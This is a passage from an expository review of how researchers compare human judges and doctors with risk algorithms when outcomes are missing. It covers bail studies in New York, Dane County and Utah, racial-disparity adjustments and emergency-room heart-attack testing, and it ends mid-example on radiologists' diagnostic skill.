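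Using straight lines to fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers estimate that the judges' misconduct rate is on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. They estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better. Nearly 70% do worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

In the raw data, only 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Some judges had little more than 100 cases, so a judge who is slightly worse than the algorithm could look better through luck. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that judges' true performance follows a bell curve. The correction gives a share for the whole court, but it can't reliably identify which judges outperform the algorithm.

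The tool would still outperform the judges on average even if the extrapolation were off by a fairly large amount. It recommends releasing about as many people as the judges release. Of the people it recommended for release and the judges did release, about 14% committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of everyone the judges released. For the tool to do no better than the judges, the people it recommended for release but the judges jailed would have needed a misconduct rate of about 30%, twice that of the people it recommended for release and the judges released.

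The comparison with chance is less reliable. Releasing people at random would give the average misconduct rate of all defendants, estimated from the straight line at 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, so for the average to be 14.7%, the people they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9%. That would mean judges were jailing unusually safe people, which is surprising because the jailed defendants had higher risk scores. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true average were 16%, the judges as a group would do slightly better than chance. The share of judges who do worse than chance also ranges from 41% to 92% depending on how the researchers fit the lines and adjust for shifts, and it is 20% if only missed court dates count as misconduct.

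Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct or defendants than others. When the researchers repeated the analysis for different types of misconduct and groups of defendants, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges do differently

To see what good judges do differently, Angelova and her co-authors compared the 43 judges who very probably do worse than the algorithm and the other 19. The group of 19 includes doubtful cases, which is why it makes up more than 10% of the judges. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Years of experience, political party and legal training made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

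The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that doesn't go into the score. As in the New York study, the researchers trained models to imitate the judges using only the facts that do. The better judges' misconduct rate was 1.7 points lower than that of the models imitating them, while the weaker judges' rate was 2.8 points higher. So departing from their usual pattern lowered misconduct for some judges and raised it for others, which an average over all judges would not show.

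The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, though such an address is a weak predictor of risk. They were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race.

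However, the better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often. If these measures reduce misconduct, a judge could have a low misconduct rate because of the conditions she set rather than her skill at choosing whom to release. The researchers cite evidence that money bail doesn't affect misconduct, but this doesn't show that treatment and supervision have no effect.

All the judges had seen the score, so the study compares human decisions made with AI to decisions made by AI alone. It can't show how well the judges would have decided without the score.

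### Measuring and removing racial disparities

An algorithm trained on released defendants may also treat Black and white defendants unequally, and missing outcomes make this hard to measure. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, 2021) define discrimination as a gap in recommended release rates between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They estimated this gap by extrapolating across 268 New York City judges, separately for each race.

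They estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants in this group (22.6% of all white defendants) but only 49% of the Black defendants in it (21.3% of all Black defendants). Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, the gap in release rates is 7.9 percentage points, even though race is not an input. An estimate from released defendants alone is only 1.2 points lower, so selective labels hid little of the disparity here.

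In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same researchers show how to remove such a gap from a simple linear risk score. Suppose that, among defendants who would behave the same way if released, 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have a felony conviction. They would code a conviction as 1 and no conviction as 0, then subtract 0.1 from the value for every Black defendant. They do this for each input and then refit the score, using extrapolation to account for the missing outcomes.

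An ordinary score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) riskier than white defendants who would behave the same way. The new score is built to have no such gap, and its mean squared error is 12.1% lower. The accuracy gain comes from accounting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduces the error by 12.5%. Removing the disparity then raises the error slightly.

The estimated gap again depends on the shape of the line used to extrapolate. For the score that accounts for missing outcomes but leaves the disparity in place, it is 2.1 points with straight lines and 4.2 with quadratic curves. Whether the adjustment brings the gap to zero therefore depends on how accurate the extrapolation is. The adjustment also uses each defendant's race explicitly, which Arnold and colleagues acknowledge could be unlawful.

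### Asking people to predict known outcomes

Researchers can avoid extrapolation by choosing cases with known outcomes and asking people to predict those outcomes from short written descriptions, or vignettes. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 vignettes, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, 65%.

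That result seemed to contradict decades of research in which formulas predicted more accurately than people. But Dressel and Farid's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and the vignettes contained only five facts, all of them useful. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four datasets, giving feedback to only some of them. In Dressel and Farid's dataset, people again did about as well as COMPAS, with 64% accuracy when they got feedback and 62% when they didn't. In the other three datasets, the algorithms were more accurate than people.

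The gap was largest without feedback and when few people reoffended. In one dataset, only 11% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. The participants had been told about the 11%, but they still predicted far too many arrests until feedback corrected them. (Predicting that nobody would be arrested is also right 89% of the time, so COMPAS's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.)

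This kind of error differs from the one Angelova and colleagues measured. Someone who overestimates everybody's risk by the same amount can still rank people correctly, and her overestimate would not affect a comparison at equal release rates. Lin and his co-authors therefore also tested how well people without feedback ranked defendants by risk. Given only a few facts, these people did about as well as a statistical model that used the same facts.

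Ten more facts, about things such as work and drug use, improved the model's ranking but hardly changed the participants'. In a dataset where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, while the half that the model rated riskiest included 80%. A random half would be expected to include 50%.

Real judges rarely learn how their decisions turned out, and they see more information than the participants did, some of it irrelevant. Both differences suggest that Dressel and Farid's design overstates how accurately people predict in practice. But the participants were not judges, and the model had access to every fact they had, so a vignette study of this kind can't show whether an experienced judge knows something useful that the model doesn't.

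## Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial

Researchers from Harvard Law School ran a trial in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a tool's advice in a random half of bail cases and decided the rest without it. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, always saw a risk score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to compare decisions by a human alone, a human with AI and AI alone, although the tool never decided a case by itself.

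### The tool and the hearing

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool used in dozens of American jurisdictions. It uses the defendant's age and facts about the current charge and criminal record, such as recent missed court dates. It does not use race or gender, or require an interview. The tool adds up points and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

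The scores work the same way everywhere, but each place has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation. This formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), also takes account of local policy, state law and the county's resources. In Dane County it recommended either a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond pays nothing to leave jail, while one with cash bail must first deposit the money. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the three levels of cash bail as one, so a false positive here is a needless demand for cash, which doesn't always lead to detention because some defendants pay.

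*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that lasted three to seven minutes. A court commissioner, acting as judge, read the charges and a police statement and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. The defender might mention the defendant's family or job, which the tool does not use. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so the trial largely tests one man's decisions.

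If the case number was even, the judge and both lawyers received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, the software refused to print one. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but the analysis that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 uses only about 40% of the cases. It covers 1,891 first arrests. Leaving out later arrests makes it less likely that the judge remembered a defendant's scores from an earlier hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the tool agreed:

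| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Cases without advice | Cases with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases when he didn't see its advice and 24.5% when he did. But he gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the advice seems to have changed who had to pay bail rather than how many people did.

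### How two unknown error rates can have a known difference

As with other bail records, we can count the false negatives in each group but not the false positives. However, we can work out how the advice changed the number of false positives. Since chance decided who was in which group, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond (a true negative) or has to pay bail (a false positive). In symbols, with Y(0) = 0 for someone who would behave on a signature bond,

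true negatives + false positives = P(Y(0) = 0)

in both groups. If the advice lowers the share of true negatives, it must therefore raise the share of false positives by the same amount.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each group has 1,000 people and N of them would behave on a signature bond.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaves (false negative) | 150 | 140 |
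| Signature bond, behaves (true negative) | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved (false positive) | N − 600 | N − 590 |

We don't know N, but it cancels out when we compare the groups. The advice prevents ten false negatives and adds ten false positives, which leaves the total number of errors unchanged. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result for any loss ratio ℓ:

change in loss = (FN with advice − FN alone) + ℓ × (TN alone − TN with advice)

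Here FN and TN are the shares of false and true negatives. If ℓ = 2, so that a needless bail is twice as bad as a missed risk, the advice in the example does harm, because the loss rises by 10 per 1,000 people. (The published article has a sign the wrong way round in the line before this theorem, but the theorem itself is correct.)

Unlike contraction, this method doesn't need to compare a lenient judge with a strict one, so it works even if a single judge hears every case. It also works however much private information the judge uses. But it doesn't measure how good the judge is. In the example, the judge alone could be wrong in anywhere from 150 to 400 cases.

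### Could the advice affect defendants directly?

The proof assumes that advice can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If advice affected behaviour in any other way, N could differ between the groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the trial's design guarantees that their assumptions hold, but the description by Greiner and colleagues gives two reasons to doubt this.

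One is that the judge usually mentioned the scores when announcing his decision in front of the defendant. A defendant who hears that she is considered high-risk might behave differently afterwards. The other seems more serious to me. When there was a printout, the county's pretrial office normally followed the tool's recommendation about how closely to supervise the defendant after release, but otherwise the staff used their own judgment. Two similar people with signature bonds could therefore get different supervision depending on their case numbers. If this made an extra 1% of people behave, the estimated change in false positives would be off by one percentage point.

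The judge also said that he got better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he did, the trial understates the difference between having the tool and never having seen it.

### No measurable benefit from the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect of the advice on false negatives, false positives or total errors, either in the whole sample or in any of the race or gender groups they examined.

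The paper describes these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. With about 945 people in each group, the margin of error for the change in total errors is roughly seven percentage points either way, before adjusting for the details of the cases. The judge's disagreement with the tool fell by only 5.6 points, so if the advice only ever moved him towards the tool, it changed about 5.6% of his decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin of error. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

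The judge thought the tool improved his decisions. When Greiner and colleagues asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished".

### Scoring a tool that never decided a case

To compare the judge with the tool alone, we can start with the 943 cases in which the judge received no advice. The judge and the tool agreed in 659 of them, so they were both right or both wrong in those cases. Any difference in their accuracy must come from the other 284.

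In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond and the tool would have set bail. We know how these people behaved. If f of them misbehaved, the judge was wrong about those f people and the tool was wrong about the other 195 − f.

In the remaining 89 cases, the judge set bail and the tool would have given a signature bond. Suppose that g of these people would have misbehaved on a signature bond. The tool was wrong about those g people and the judge was wrong about the other 89 − g. This gives

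tool's errors − judge's errors = (195 − f + g) − (f + 89 − g) = 106 − 2f + 2g

Nobody knows g, but it must be between 0 and 89. The tool therefore makes between 106 − 2f and 284 − 2f more errors than the judge.

Suppose f is 40, an invented figure. Then the tool makes between 26 and 204 more errors than the judge, so it does worse whatever the 89 people would have done. It makes between 66 and 155 more false positives, and between 40 fewer and 49 more false negatives. The tool is therefore certainly harsher on people who would have behaved, but we can't tell whether it misses fewer of those who wouldn't.

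Ben-Michael and colleagues get sharper bounds by also using the cases with advice. The tool would release about the same kind of people in both groups, so what we learn about it from one group applies to the other. The judge set bail for only 70 of these people when he had advice, compared with 89 when he didn't, so fewer outcomes are missing. This alone would narrow the range by about a fifth. The researchers also calculate the bounds separately for different kinds of defendants, which can narrow the range further.

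### How much harsher is too harsh?

The real results are much like those in the invented example. The tool alone would produce significantly more false positives than the judge, but the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. When the outcome was new crime, the extra false positives were clearest among men and non-white defendants.

Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on the loss ratio. In the example, the tool at best prevents 40 false negatives and adds 66 false positives. The judge is certain to be better if a needless bail is more than 40/66, or about 0.61, times as bad as a missed risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated similar thresholds from the real data, allowing for sampling error. They prefer the judge when the ratio is at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. The published threshold for new crime of any kind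 is 1.78.

So if you think a needless bail is exactly as bad as a missed court date, you can't tell from these data whether the judge or the tool is better. The article's summary, that replacing the judge with the tool gives worse performance, is a bit too strong. It holds for false positives, but whether it holds for total errors depends on which outcome is counted.

I wouldn't give much weight to the low threshold for violent crime, though it looks like strong support for the judge. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so almost any demand for bail counts as a false positive on this measure. A rule that never set bail might beat both the judge and the tool. Wisconsin law also limits the amount of bail to what is necessary to make the defendant appear in court. Missed court dates are therefore the fairest test of these decisions, and on that test the evidence against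 the tool is weaker.

The researchers found no loss ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the data favoured the tool. But this method makes it very hard to show that a tool is better. In the simple version above, the worst case is that all 89 people would have misbehaved on the tool's signature bonds. The tool could then be shown to be better only if more than 89 of the other 195 people had misbehaved and needless bail mattered little enough.

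Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which the judge should see or follow the advice, and found that these were cases with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. Showing the advice only in those cases would reduce errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### An early test of a language model

The same method can compare the judge with any rule that can be run on the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the tool's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, it chose cash bail more often than the judge did and made substantially more false positives.

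This result is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved a lot since then. The researchers also tested only one prompt, which instructed the model to set bail if the risks were "too high" without defining how high that was. A different instruction might have made the same model more lenient. The model also had no information about what the lawyers had said in court. The data are public, so researchers can repeat the test with newer models.

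### Why the outcomes did not change

The county wanted to know whether the tool would reduce crime, missed court dates and time in jail. Researchers can measure these effects by comparing what happened to defendants in the two groups, without counting anyone's errors. In their interim report on 2,262 cases, Greiner and colleagues found no significant differences but warned that it was too early to draw conclusions.

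*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after a two-year follow-up. The advice changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond without advice and 45% with it. But 28% of all defendants in the group with advice were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

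Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the tool was bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because closer supervision of high-scoring defendants could have hidden some of the difference in risk.

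The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the choice makes no difference for the rest. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could not have reduced crime or missed court dates by much.

The analysis of errors helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Errors depend on whether the judge set bail for people who would have misbehaved without it, so better advice could reduce errors even if bail deterred nobody. Errors didn't measurably fall, which suggests that bail's weak effect isn't the only explanation. The tool may have been inaccurate, or it may have given the judge little information he didn't already have. But this evidence is weak, because the trial was too small to detect a modest fall in errors.

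### Why New York came out differently

An algorithm did better than the judges in New York, but the tool in Dane County did worse, at least on false positives. Both results can be true because the studies tested different things.

The New York algorithm was trained on a very large number of local cases and could combine facts in complicated ways. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few facts, with the same scoring in every jurisdiction. But the tool that Angelova and colleagues studied was also a simple points system, and it did better than most of the judges who overruled it.

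A more important difference is probably the threshold each study used for setting bail. The New York researchers let the algorithm release as many people as the judges did, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged. In the cases without advice, the tool would have set bail for 344 people, while the judge set it for 238. A tool that sets bail for more people will tend to produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants well.

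For example, suppose that 200 of the 943 people would misbehave and that the tool ranks everyone perfectly by risk. If it sets bail for the riskiest 344, it catches all 200 but also makes 144 false positives. Suppose the judge sets bail for 238 people, of whom only 100 would have misbehaved. He makes 138 false positives, six fewer than the tool, but misses 100 people the tool catches.

The tool's own cut-off is the right one to test if a county plans to follow the recommendations as they are. But the cut-off came from the local formula and could be changed without altering the scores. The judge paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores because he doubted that the formula was based on evidence.

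How harsh the tool looks also depends on the judges it is compared with. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah, where the judges were generally stricter than the same tool. In more than half of the cases where they did not see the tool's advice, they set cash bail although it recommended release.

### When both outcomes matter

In all of these comparisons, whether a decision counts as correct depends only on what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. That simplification is hard to accept if bail deters only about 5% of people, because much of the bail counted as correct would then prevent nothing.

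To take this into account, we need to know how each defendant would behave under either decision. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups, which statisticians call principal strata:

| Group | With a signature bond | With cash bail | Decision that counts as correct in Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime | Signature bond |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime | Cash bail |
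| Hopeless | New crime | New crime | Cash bail |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime | Signature bond |

An ordinary risk score can't separate "preventable" from "hopeless" defendants, because both would commit a crime on a signature bond. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score that would estimate the probability that a defendant belongs to each group. They haven't built one for any court, but they explain how to define one and evaluate decisions with it.

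A court would also have to say how good or bad each decision is for each group. These values are called counterfactual utilities, because they depend partly on what would have happened under the decision the judge didn't make. For example, neither a "safe" nor a "preventable" defendant will commit a crime if given cash bail, but the court can assign a lower value to bail for the "safe" defendant because it was unnecessary.

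Some statisticians think such preferences are irrational. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. One option kills you with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, so you should obviously choose the second. But suppose you get full credit for surviving with the first option when the second would have killed you, and half credit for the reverse. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected credit is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the first option and 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42 for the second, so you would choose the more dangerous option.

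Koch and colleagues reply that the same preference can be reasonable in a bail hearing. With the same numbers, cash bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of defendants and cause one for about 12%. Someone who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could prefer release, even though slightly more people would be arrested again.

Another objection is that counterfactual preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are about everything that could have happened as well as what did. The circles can appear when we look only at what did happen. I find the proof of consistency convincing. But many strange preferences become consistent if we describe the outcomes in enough detail, so consistency doesn't establish whether a court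 should have counterfactual preferences.

In practice, there is also no way to see the same defendant under both decisions. Imai and colleagues deal with this by requiring the utility to be additive, meaning that it is a sum of one term for the outcome under the chosen decision and one for each outcome under the alternatives, with no extra term for particular combinations. The average utility then depends only on how common each outcome is under each decision, and not on how one person's outcomes under different decisions are related. The roulette utility isn't additive, which is why the example had to assume independence. So at least some preferences that put special weight on causing harm can't be evaluated this way.

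With only two decisions and two outcomes, every additive counterfactual utility can be rewritten as an ordinary one. The new framework therefore adds something only when there are more options, as in Utah, where judges chose among release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

Even with an additive utility, researchers must assume that defendants with the same records who received different decisions were otherwise alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't need this assumption in Dane County. The assumption is plausible in Utah, because the judges decided without a hearing, using files that the researchers also obtained, including the police statements. It would be much harder to defend in Dane County, where the judge had also listened to the lawyers.

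## Testing for heart attacks in the emergency room

When a doctor sends a patient home without a heart test, nobody checks for a blocked artery, just as nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. But an untreated blockage often harms the patient within weeks, and researchers can look for that harm in later records.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) compared AI and human judgment about testing for heart attacks, using 246,265 visits to the emergency room of a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, such as people with dementia or cancer that had spread. They kept patients with every kind of complaint, including sprained ankles, because a blocked artery can cause nausea or weakness instead of chest pain.

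The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Doctors sometimes order a cheaper stress test first, which monitors the heart while it works harder than usual. Only 2.9% of visits led to either test within ten days. Doctors normally treat a blockage with bypass surgery or a stent, a metal tube that opens the artery, so the researchers counted a test as positive if either treatment followed. By this proxy, 14.6% of tests were positive.

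### Reading over-testing from the results

The researchers' model combines boosted trees, like those in the New York bail study, with a form of regression that discards the less useful variables. It uses 16,405 facts that were on file when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. It learned mostly from the results of tested patients. The researchers applied it to the quarter of patients they had kept out of the training data, and divided the tested patients in that group into fifths by predicted risk.

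| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients at this risk whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

These results show over-testing directly. Doctors had the information that was missing from the file when they chose to test the patients in the lowest fifth, yet only about one test in 90 was positive, so the extra information didn't make these tests worthwhile on average. This finding doesn't depend on the model being accurate, because the model only picks out the group and the evidence comes from the actual test results.

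A common limit on the cost of a test is $150,000 per year of life saved, and 62% of the tests exceeded it. The average across all tests was $89,714 per year, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the hospital tested sensibly.

The cost figures depend on some assumptions. Based on clinical trials, the researchers assumed that treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter. They also counted only the benefit of the stent or surgery that followed a test, leaving out the value of a negative result that reassures a patient or leads the doctor to another diagnosis. But even with the most favourable treatment effect they considered, tests in the lowest fifth cost over a million dollars per year of life gained.

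### The patients nobody tested

Under-testing is harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, and we can't tell from the table how many of the others had a blockage. An earlier study of medical scans, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), identified under-testing from cases where doctors' decisions departed from predicted risk. This method works only if the researchers can recover the true risk from the file.

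The model's predictions for untested patients clearly couldn't be taken at face value. They implied that testing the high-risk patients among them would produce 2,738 positive results, when the hospital's actual tests on the same sample of visits had produced 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that part of the reason was the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors could see but the model's data didn't include. When they trained a second model using the tracings they had for some patients, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for every one of the untested patients at highest risk. The bail researchers had to infer whether such private information mattered, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer could measure the effect of some of it.

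The researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks among untested patients in the 30 days after the visit, rather than imputing test results. About 1.1% of untested patients had one of these events. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%, so the average risk was too low to justify testing everybody.

But 15.6% of the untested patients in the top tenth of predicted risk had an event, as did 6.8% of those in the next tenth. These two groups make up only 0.9% of the untested, because the tenths are based on tested patients, who are at higher risk. The first figure is very uncertain because it comes from roughly 90 visits. Together, though, the two groups include over 500 visits, and their combined rate of 8.3% is still about four times the guideline threshold.

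This method assumes that the later events reflect blockages that a test would have found. It may miss some blockages, because a patient who had a heart attack and went to another hospital is counted only if she died. It may also count some events that blockages didn't cause, since people with a high predicted risk probably die more often from other causes too. In the riskiest quarter, 3.3% died within 30 days, but 4.9% had either a dangerous rhythm or a late diagnosis confirmed by a blood test, so the rate exceeds 2% even without counting deaths from unknown causes.

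### Perhaps the test was unsuitable

A doctor might have recognised the danger and still had a good reason not to test. Some patients are too frail for catheterisation or surgery, and a test is of little use if no treatment can follow. High event rates among these patients would then confirm a risk the doctor already knew about, without showing that she had made a mistake.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer had tried to exclude such patients from the start. They removed patients with a poor prognosis. They also removed untested patients whose records showed heart damage by the end of the visit, assuming the doctor had noticed the damage and decided against invasive treatment. Among the remaining patients, those they thought doctors should have tested were 58.5 years old on average, compared with 57.8 for tested patients and 68.5 for patients with known reasons to avoid treatment.

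Their better reply is that doctors who worry about a frail patient's heart still order an ECG, which is cheap and painless and helps them choose drugs and decide how closely to monitor the patient. If doctors had knowingly spared the untested patients a risky procedure, those without even an ECG should have done well. Yet 4.3% of the highest-risk untested patients without an ECG had an event within 30 days. That rate is lower than the 7.5% for all highest-risk untested patients, so some of the apparent under-testing reflected good judgment, but it is still about twice the threshold. Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in these patients rather than weighed it against the dangers of treatment.

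### Shifts that test more

None of this shows that a test would have helped, so the researchers used differences between shifts to find out. Nurses at the entrance see each patient first, and what they notice and pass on can influence whether the doctor orders a test. Patients who arrive at the same hour on the same day of the week get one team or another largely by luck, much like the choice of judge in New York.

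On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no healthier over the following year. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones.

This comparison requires patients to be similar across shifts, and they roughly were. Predicted risk differed slightly, but age, sex and income did not differ measurably. The comparison also requires that the shift affected survival only through heart testing, which is more doubtful. A nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may also get the patient seen sooner or treated for something else. The researchers reply that generally better care would have helped other patients too. But 7.7% of the highest-risk group died within a year, compared with 1.6% of all patients,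 so this group also had the most to gain from better care of any kind.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the quarter of shifts with the most testing, doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If the fall in deaths corresponds to that gap, about 26 extra tests per 100 patients saved between two and three lives. Fewer than half of these tests lead to treatment, so roughly one life would have been saved for every four or five people treated. That is hard to believe in a group where fewer than 8% die within a year. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and the true benefit could be much smaller.

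The amount of under-testing is therefore uncertain. The researchers' estimates of the missing tests range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors currently perform. The upper figure assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested ones with the same predicted risk, which the ECG evidence makes unlikely. The researchers also found both kinds of error in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people. Those records had no ECGs or shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat the strongest checks.

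### Wrong about whom to test

Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge risk, because being paid for each test could explain why hospitals order too many, but not why the same doctors also fail to test people at high risk. In particular, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Doctors also seemed to use too few facts. The model that best predicted whom they would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224.

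Policies that try to reduce testing may reduce it for high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. Doctors on the lowest-testing shifts did 87% fewer tests on low-risk patients than doctors on the highest-testing shifts, but also 82% fewer on high-risk patients. Similarly, New York's stricter judges jailed extra defendants at many levels of risk. In one simulation of better-targeted testing, the hospital would do 47% fewer tests in total, and 29% of the tests it did would be for patients whom doctors currently leave untested.

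The study supports giving doctors the model's prediction as a prompt to look again, but it does not show that the model should decide alone. The model's predictions for untested patients were far too high, and the doctors corrected many of them with information it lacked.

### Trials in which AI advised the doctor

The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) describes RAPIDxAI, a trial of AI advice. Researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian emergency departments to use or not use an AI tool for patients with raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The tool estimated the likelihood that a patient had a type 1 heart attack, the kind that usually calls for opening an artery, and recommended what to do.

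Among patients whose diagnosis was something else, 5.2% had their arteries examined by catheter in the departments with the tool, compared with 9.4% in the others. Deaths and heart attacks within 30 days did not rise, which suggests that many of the avoided procedures would have been unnecessary. But the tool produced no measurable improvement in health. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in departments with the tool and 26.4% in the others had died of heart disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble.

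The tool doesn't seem to have reduced under-testing. Medicom (2024) reports that patients with type 1 heart attacks got more of the recommended drugs but no more invasive procedures. The trial was also poorly suited to finding the patients who most worried Mullainathan and Obermeyer, because it enrolled only people with a raised troponin result and a suspected heart problem. In the American study, 41.2% of the highest-risk patients had neither a heart test nor a troponin result.

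Studies that check every patient's diagnosis can also leave out people whom doctors didn't suspect of having a heart attack. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, experts determined whether each of 12,630 emergency patients had suffered a heart attack, so the diagnosis didn't depend on which tests the doctors had ordered. Given one patient with a heart attack and one without, the AI rated the first as riskier 78% of the time in one group of patients and 84% in the other. But doctors had already suspected a heart attack in all of these patients.

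A British trial, PROTEUS, tested AI advice on which patients should have their arteries examined after a stress test. The American College of Cardiology's *PROTEUS and RAPIDxAI Studies Explore Use of AI in the ED* (2024) reports no significant difference in how appropriate the decisions were with and without AI. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority*, put the result less favourably. The trial didn't show that decisions with AI were worse, but it couldn't rule out that they were worse by more than the margin its designers had set.

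### Skill, or willingness to diagnose?

A doctor who finds more disease may be better at recognising it, or just more willing to diagnose it. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated these explanations for radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia. If a radiologist wrongly clears a patient, the pneumonia is often found at a later visit. Chance largely determines which radiologist a patient gets, so two radiologists at the same hospital should see about the same number of true cases.

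In a hypothetical example, two radiologists each see 1,000 patients. N patients in each group have pneumonia, and every missed case is later discovered.

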